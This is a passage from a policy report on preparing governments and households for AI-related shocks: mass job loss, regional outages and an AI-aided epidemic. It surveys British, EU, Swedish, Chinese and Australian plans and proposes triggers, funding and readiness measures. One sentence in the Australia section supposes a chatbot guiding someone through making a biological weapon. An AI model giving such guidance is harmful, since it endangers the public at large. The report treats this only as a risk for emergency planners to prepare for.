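Defenders of exit taxes reply that the right to leave does not include a right to take untaxed gains along. A country can fairly tax a fortune that its courts, schools and workers helped build, wherever the owner lives next. The position is reasonable if the tax covers only gains made while the owner lived in the country, applies only above a high threshold and exempts refugees.

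The person leaving should also have time to pay, because a founder may own valuable shares but little cash. Sweden, for example, can tax capital gains for ten years after someone moves away, but only when the person sells.

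## Writing and testing the plan

Even a government that keeps its richest taxpayers has to decide before a shock who will act, who will pay and what event will trigger the plan. Few governments have done this for AI, but many have general emergency plans they can build on.

### Britain's plan

The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan (2025) divides the work between four groups. Where they can, households should prepare for emergencies and look out for vulnerable neighbours. Company boards should discuss resilience often and strengthen their cyber defences. Charities, faith groups and volunteers should join in official planning and exercises. Each government department plans for the risks in its own field, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, takes the lead when a crisis affects the whole country.

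The UK Government launched new advice for households on October 22, 2026. Its *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) includes a torch, a radio, cash, essential medicine, three days of food that needs no cooking, and three litres of drinking water per person per day. A family of four needs 36 litres for three days. The aim, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), is to let emergency services concentrate on the people who need them most.

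Volunteers get little government funding for their part. The Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (July 2026) describes a fund of up to £2.5 million to support civil society in England from October 2026 to March 2029. That is at most £1 million a year, or less than 2 pence per person. If a local coordinator costs £40,000 a year, the fund could pay for 25 across England. Flood and coastal defences get £4.2 billion over three years. Such defences cost more to build than volunteers cost to support, and charities have other income, but 25 coordinators could not organise visits to everyone in England who lives alone.

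The progress report has one sentence on AI's risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, followed by material on cyberattacks and deepfakes. It contains no measure for mass unemployment. Officials have checked how ready local emergency planners are for floods, fuel shortages, telecoms failures and many other hazards, but not for mass layoffs.

The UK government separates acute risks, which may need an emergency response, from chronic ones, which it handles through longer-term policy changes. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks. Losing a tenth of all jobs in a year doesn't fit either category well, because it is too slow for an emergency control room to manage and too fast for ordinary benefits reform.

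Ministers have focused on monitoring. Westminster Brief's *AI labour market changes* reports a House of Lords exchange in which a minister described a new AI and the Future of Work Unit that tracks effects on the labour market in real time. Another peer replied that the government did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI displaces workers much faster than new jobs appear. Parallel Parliament's *Conditions of Employment* (2026) records the business minister Kate Dearden saying in May 2026 that monitoring would let the government respond quickly, alongside investment in training. But monitoring only helps laid-off workers if it leads to a payment.

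Officials can now run the missing test using the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It describes five possible futures without any new British policy, so that departments can try their own policies in each. Two of the five involve widespread job losses, and in one of these, "Transformation Economy", most AI profits also go overseas. A plan to pay for benefits by taxing AI profits at home would fail in that future.

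### The EU, Sweden, China and Australia

The European Commission has recommended 72 hours of self-sufficiency since March 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025). In November 2026 it issued non-binding guidelines for national governments, which also cover lessons for young children and clearer information for people with disabilities (The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* (2026)). The European Commission's *Preparedness* also lists planned actions beyond households, including an EU stockpiling strategy and minimum preparedness requirements.

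Sweden's government advises households to be able to manage for a week. Under its "total defence" system, residents aged 16 to 70 have a duty to help if there is a war or a threat of one, and employers and public offices also prepare for their own roles. In a long outage, a week's supplies would give the authorities four more days to organise deliveries than the British or EU target would. The system is less useful against mass job loss, because people out of work mainly need an income.

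China has gone furthest in naming AI as a source of emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis and urges Australia to write one.

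Australia has said it will handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. The Strategist objects that officials would probably treat them as cyber incidents, which the framework defines as events affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that guides someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. The wrong minister might take charge, and the AI developers and data centre operators who understand the problem might first meet the emergency planners during the crisis.

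The proposal's most useful element is a set of decisions to prepare in advance, such as restricting access to a model, pausing or rolling back a service, and isolating the affected systems. The plan would state who can authorise each step and what else that step would stop from working. Britain needs such a plan too, because the UK Government acknowledges that it has few legal means to intervene quickly against a company's will. A review of the country's emergency law is due to report in March 2027.

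A separate AI plan could also waste effort, since a family without electricity needs the same help whether an AI agent or a storm caused the failure. Planners can avoid this by keeping one general plan for the consequences and adding a short AI section on stopping the cause. Neither the Chinese plan, as The Strategist describes it, nor the Australian proposal deals with mass job loss, so planners have to write that part almost from scratch.

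### A model plan for three shocks

The table sets out a plan for the earlier example region, which has two million residents, including one million workers earning $50,000 a year. The thresholds are judgements that a planner should adjust to local conditions.

| | A tenth of jobs lost in a year | Two-week regional outage | AI-aided epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household minimum | One month's essential spending in cash savings | Food and water for three days, or a week if possible; torch, radio, cash, medicine | Two weeks of food; a respirator that fits each person |
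| Community's role | Help people claim benefits | Check on people living alone, run heated halls | Leave food and medicine on doorsteps |
| Firms' duties | Report payrolls monthly, give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs | Keep essential services going for three days without the grid or internet | Provide sick pay, keep shifts apart |
| State's duties | Pay claims within two weeks, extend benefits, help people find work | Direct the repair, deliver water and fuel, restrict any AI system involved | Detect and trace cases, supply tests and vaccines, restrict any AI system involved |
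| Trigger | Jobs 2% below their level six months earlier | Power or payments down for a fifth of customers: medical checks after one hour, full plan after six | One cluster of severe, unexplained illness for testing and supplies; sustained spread for restrictions |
| Funding | Payroll contributions and a reserve, then borrowing repaid from taxes on wages and profits | A small charge on energy and payments, with a national backstop | National taxes, with supply contracts signed in advance |

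When jobs disappear, a household needs enough cash to last until its first benefit payment, and more people can save one month's spending than the usual three. Many people who may qualify for benefits never apply, so volunteers can help with claims. Employers should report layoffs early because they know about them first. The state has to pay because such a large shared loss would exhaust a local fund. The trigger is based on job numbers because unemployment figures miss some people who lose their jobs. Funding comes first from a reserve, which is available immediately, and repayments come from profits because wages will have fallen.

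Giving the extra 100,000 unemployed people half pay for a year would cost $2.5 billion. Suppose the region has built a $500 million reserve by saving $100 per worker per year for five years. If the jobs disappear at an even pace, the reserve will run out in the eighth month. The government should therefore arrange to borrow when the trigger goes off, before the reserve runs out. Borrowing the other $2 billion and repaying it over ten years would cost each of the 900,000 remaining workers $222 a year before interest, or $111 if taxes on profits covered half.

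In the outage, households cover the first three days because the authorities need time to organise deliveries. If the taps also run dry, two million people need six million litres of drinking water a day, or 300 lorry loads of 20,000 litres. If half of them have stored enough for a week, that drops to 150 loads a day on days four to seven. Neighbours check on people living alone because they can walk there when phones and petrol pumps don't work. Firms that provide essential services need their own backups because nobody else can run their equipment. The state directs repairs and deliveries because it can set priorities between competing needs. Once the plan is triggered, medical checks come first because some portable oxygen batteries last only two hours. Everyone who uses the networks contributes through a small charge, much as Finland funds its emergency stocks with a levy on energy. The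 national government covers losses too large for the region.

A wider attack could leave no unharmed region to send help, so local backups matter more. In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired US Army officer George Franco recommends a military rule called PACE, which stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A supermarket could take cards over its usual connection, then cards over another supplier's mobile network, then cash, and as a last resort paper vouchers that the government has promised to redeem. The government has to make that promise before the outage, or the supermarket will have no reason to accept the vouchers.

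In the epidemic, stored food, doorstep deliveries and sick pay all help people keep their distance, though the state should reimburse small firms for the sick pay. The state has to provide detection and vaccines because no household or town can. The first trigger is a single cluster of cases because infections multiply while officials wait. National taxes should fund the response because everyone benefits when an outbreak stops early, and the state has to sign supply contracts beforehand because every country will want the same supplies at once.

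### People who cannot afford the minimum

Some people may be unable to follow this advice, an objection Euronews raises in the title of *Europe wants households ready for crises. What if you can't prepare?* (2026). The UK Government's *Be ready for emergencies* acknowledges that not everyone can follow every step. The government worked on the advice with charities, including some that support people who use food banks. Some steps are free, such as joining the register that tells energy and water companies which customers need extra help. For the rest, the checklist suggests that people with spare items consider donating them.

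Donations are a poor basis for a national plan because they depend on who has generous neighbours. The government could buy the supplies instead. Giving £40 of food, water and basic equipment to a fifth of England's roughly 24 million households would cost about £190 million. That is 77 times the civil society fund, but if the supplies last five years, the cost is £38 million a year. Because the evidence for emergency kits is so weak, the money should go first to batteries for people who depend on medical equipment, and then to water containers and food for the poorest households.

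The government should send these items automatically to people who already receive means-tested benefits, because an application form would exclude some of those who most need help. Food banks and doctors' surgeries could reach people missing from the benefit records, such as those with no fixed address. In an epidemic, the same channels could hand out free respirators and show people how to check the fit.

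Savings are harder to replace with a parcel. In the region above, where half pay is about $480 a week, the state could advance two weeks' benefit, or $960, within three days of a claim. If 37,000 of the 100,000 people had almost no savings, advances to them would total about $36 million. The state would recover most of this through small deductions from later payments. A fraudster could take the first $960, but the state would have time to check the claim before paying more.

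### Choosing triggers

A trigger should depend on something officials can measure quickly and ministers cannot easily redefine. It should not require proof that AI caused the damage, because establishing the cause can take months, as it did after the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and the reason for a layoff may never be clear.

Senator Wyden's bill uses the unemployment rate, an obvious trigger for extra benefits, but the rate can react slowly to the kind of job losses AI might cause. Suppose unemployment in a region starts at 4%, a tenth of all jobs disappear evenly over a year, and extra benefits begin when the three-month average reaches 5.5%. If everyone who loses a job looks for another, benefits begin in the third month. They begin in the fifth month if half of those people stop looking, and in the eighth if three quarters do. A trigger based on a 2% fall in jobs would start them in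 the third month in all three cases.

Britain already collects data that could trigger the plan. Employers report their employees' pay to the tax office on or before each payday, and the government publishes a first count of employees within weeks. The government often revises that count later, so the law should say that nobody has to repay benefits because of a revision. Payroll records also leave out the self-employed, so a sharp rise in benefit claims from translators, illustrators and other freelancers should trigger the plan too.

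The American recession of 2008–09 would also have triggered the 2% rule. This is acceptable because people who lose their jobs in a recession also need the money.

Ending the extra benefits requires a different measure from starting them. If the region lost a tenth of its jobs and employment stayed at the lower level, the comparison with six months earlier would soon show no fall, and the benefits would end while 100,000 people were still out of work. Benefits should start when jobs fall quickly but continue until employment is close to its old level. If that hasn't happened after two years, the law should require the legislature to vote on a longer-term income scheme.

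Every trigger will sometimes cause a false alarm. Let F be the cost of acting when there is no real emergency, and D the extra damage from waiting when there is one. Acting early is worthwhile if the chance p of a real emergency is high enough:

*act when p > F / (F + D)*

Suppose testing people around a suspicious cluster and opening the stockpile costs $10 million, and waiting for certainty would add $490 million in damage if the outbreak is real. Officials should act if the chance of a real outbreak is above 2%. Closing schools and workplaces might cost $2 billion and prevent $3 billion in damage, so officials should wait until the chance is above 40%. These amounts are invented, but they illustrate why officials would start cheap measures early and expensive ones later under the model plan.

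Waiting is particularly harmful in an epidemic. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay means about 25 times as many people are infected when the response begins.

### Measuring whether a place is ready

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to judge how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. It sorts measurable indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. Coping capacity is what a country can use to respond and recover straight after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that reduce future harm.

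The framework's first version deals with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. The table lists some of its indicators and adds a column for job loss, which Gandhi and colleagues do not cover.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Job loss (suggested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health; normal hospital capacity | Share of workers whose tasks AI can do; share without a month's savings |
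| Coping capacity | Number of security specialists; how widely organisations install updates | Emergency plans; trained medics; medicine stockpiles | Share of claims paid within two weeks; reserve per worker |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards | Screening of DNA orders; long-term health planning | Share of benefit funding that doesn't depend on wages |

When Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, they found several areas to improve, including medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. But they could not tell whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, and a country can rank near the top and still be badly prepared if every other country is too. One of those sources, the Global Health Security Index, was among the readiness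 scores that did not predict COVID-19 infection rates in the study of 177 countries.

A planner can avoid part of this problem by measuring a region against its own promises. If the plan says that the state will pay claims within two weeks, the planner should record how many it pays on time. This gives a clear standard, but it cannot show whether the promise was ambitious enough.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extended the framework to companies that offer AI agents to others. They drew up 16 indicators, such as whether customers can stop an agent quickly and whether the company reports incidents publicly. They then searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

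Microsoft's documents best covered the indicators where safety also helps to sell products, such as checking agents' identities and defending against hackers. Coverage was weaker on limits the company would not cross, duties to shut down systems in an emergency, compensation for people harmed and public reporting of incidents. The number of matching passages was a poor guide to commitment, since risk thresholds had the most matches even though coverage of firm limits was among the weaker areas.

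The study covers only Microsoft's disclosures, which may differ from what the company does. The study's list of gaps is still useful to anyone who buys AI agents. A hospital, for example, could refuse to sign a contract until the supplier states who can switch the agent off, how quickly the supplier must report a failure and what it will pay if the agent causes harm.

### Exercises and outside critics

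Exercises can test whether people will know what to do in an emergency, which indicators cannot show. Britain tested this for a pandemic with Exercise PEGASUS, its largest ever exercise of the kind. Government departments, local emergency planners, businesses and charities worked through an outbreak over three main days. According to the Cabinet Office, the early findings shaped a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and officials aimed to publish a full report in the winter.

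An exercise like this can reveal that two departments each expect the other to deliver food. It is less likely to reveal that a warehouse is full of expired masks, or that staff are exhausted in the tenth week. Planners should therefore add smaller tests of real equipment:

- **Job loss:** Send the benefit system thirty times its normal weekly number of dummy claims, roughly the jump that American states faced in 2020.
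- **Outage:** Run a clinic's office and a food warehouse for a day without the grid or internet, with staff ready to reconnect them if anyone is in danger.
- **Epidemic:** Open stockpile boxes at random, check the contents and time how long they take to reach a care home.

Officials also need critics who did not write the plan. In 2026 the British government used a red team, a group that challenges a plan's assumptions to find weaknesses. The team examined the government's own assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. The Cabinet Office says departments are now dealing with the problems the team found, but its progress report does not list them.

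The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry recommended an independent body, set up by law, to assess how ready the country was. The government chose panels of outside experts instead, arguing that ministers must remain responsible for the plans. The chairs come from outside government, and the panels can read documents and interview officials. The government promised to start convening them by the end of 2025, but by July 2026 the Cabinet Office had reported only a pilot.

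Panels can be just as critical as a permanent body, but they are easier to delay or ignore. A government that uses them should publish their recommendations, except for details that would help an attacker, and respond to each one by a fixed date. A panel on AI job loss would be a good first one, because it could put the peer's question to officials and make them test the benefit system against the "Transformation Economy" scenario.

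### How plans fail

Some failures show up months before a crisis if someone is responsible for looking.

| Failure | First sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without supplies | More people know the advice, but poor households own no more than before | Deliver supplies directly |
| Benefits that pay late | Claims arrive faster than staff decide them | Pay an advance and check details afterwards |
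| Triggers tied to slow statistics | Rent arrears and food bank visits rise while the official measure barely moves | Use payroll and claims data |
| Reserves spent early | The government "borrows" from the reserve in a good year or skips a contribution | Limit withdrawals by law and publish the balance |
| Backups that share a supplier | Two supposedly separate systems fail together | Trace each system back to its power, cloud and AI providers |

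The British government already runs a yearly survey of how prepared people are. If it publishes the results by income, it can detect the first failure at little extra cost.

Payment delays grow quickly. An office that can decide 5,000 claims a week but receives 7,000 will have a backlog of 20,000 after ten weeks, so a new claimant will wait four weeks for a decision. Managers who watch only the average wait for claims already paid will notice the backlog too late, because that figure leaves out everyone still in the queue.

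If ministers can use a reserve freely, they may spend it before an election, but if the law allows withdrawals only for listed emergencies, the money may be unavailable in one that nobody foresaw. One solution is to release the money automatically when a predefined condition is met and require a two-thirds vote in the legislature for any other use.

Shared suppliers are the easiest danger to overlook, because a company may not know which cloud its suppliers use. If a payment service and its backup each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down 0.01% of the time. If they run on the same cloud, and it fails 0.5% of the time, both will be down at least 0.5% of the time, which is at least 50 times as often.

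Britain is bringing its financial sector's most critical outside suppliers under financial regulators' supervision. It is also mapping how its essential services depend on one another. The map can show, for example, that a data centre relies on a single source of power. AI providers belong on it too. A hospital with perfect offline copies of its records may still be unable to use them if its staff rely on an AI assistant to restore the systems and that assistant runs on the cloud that has just failed.
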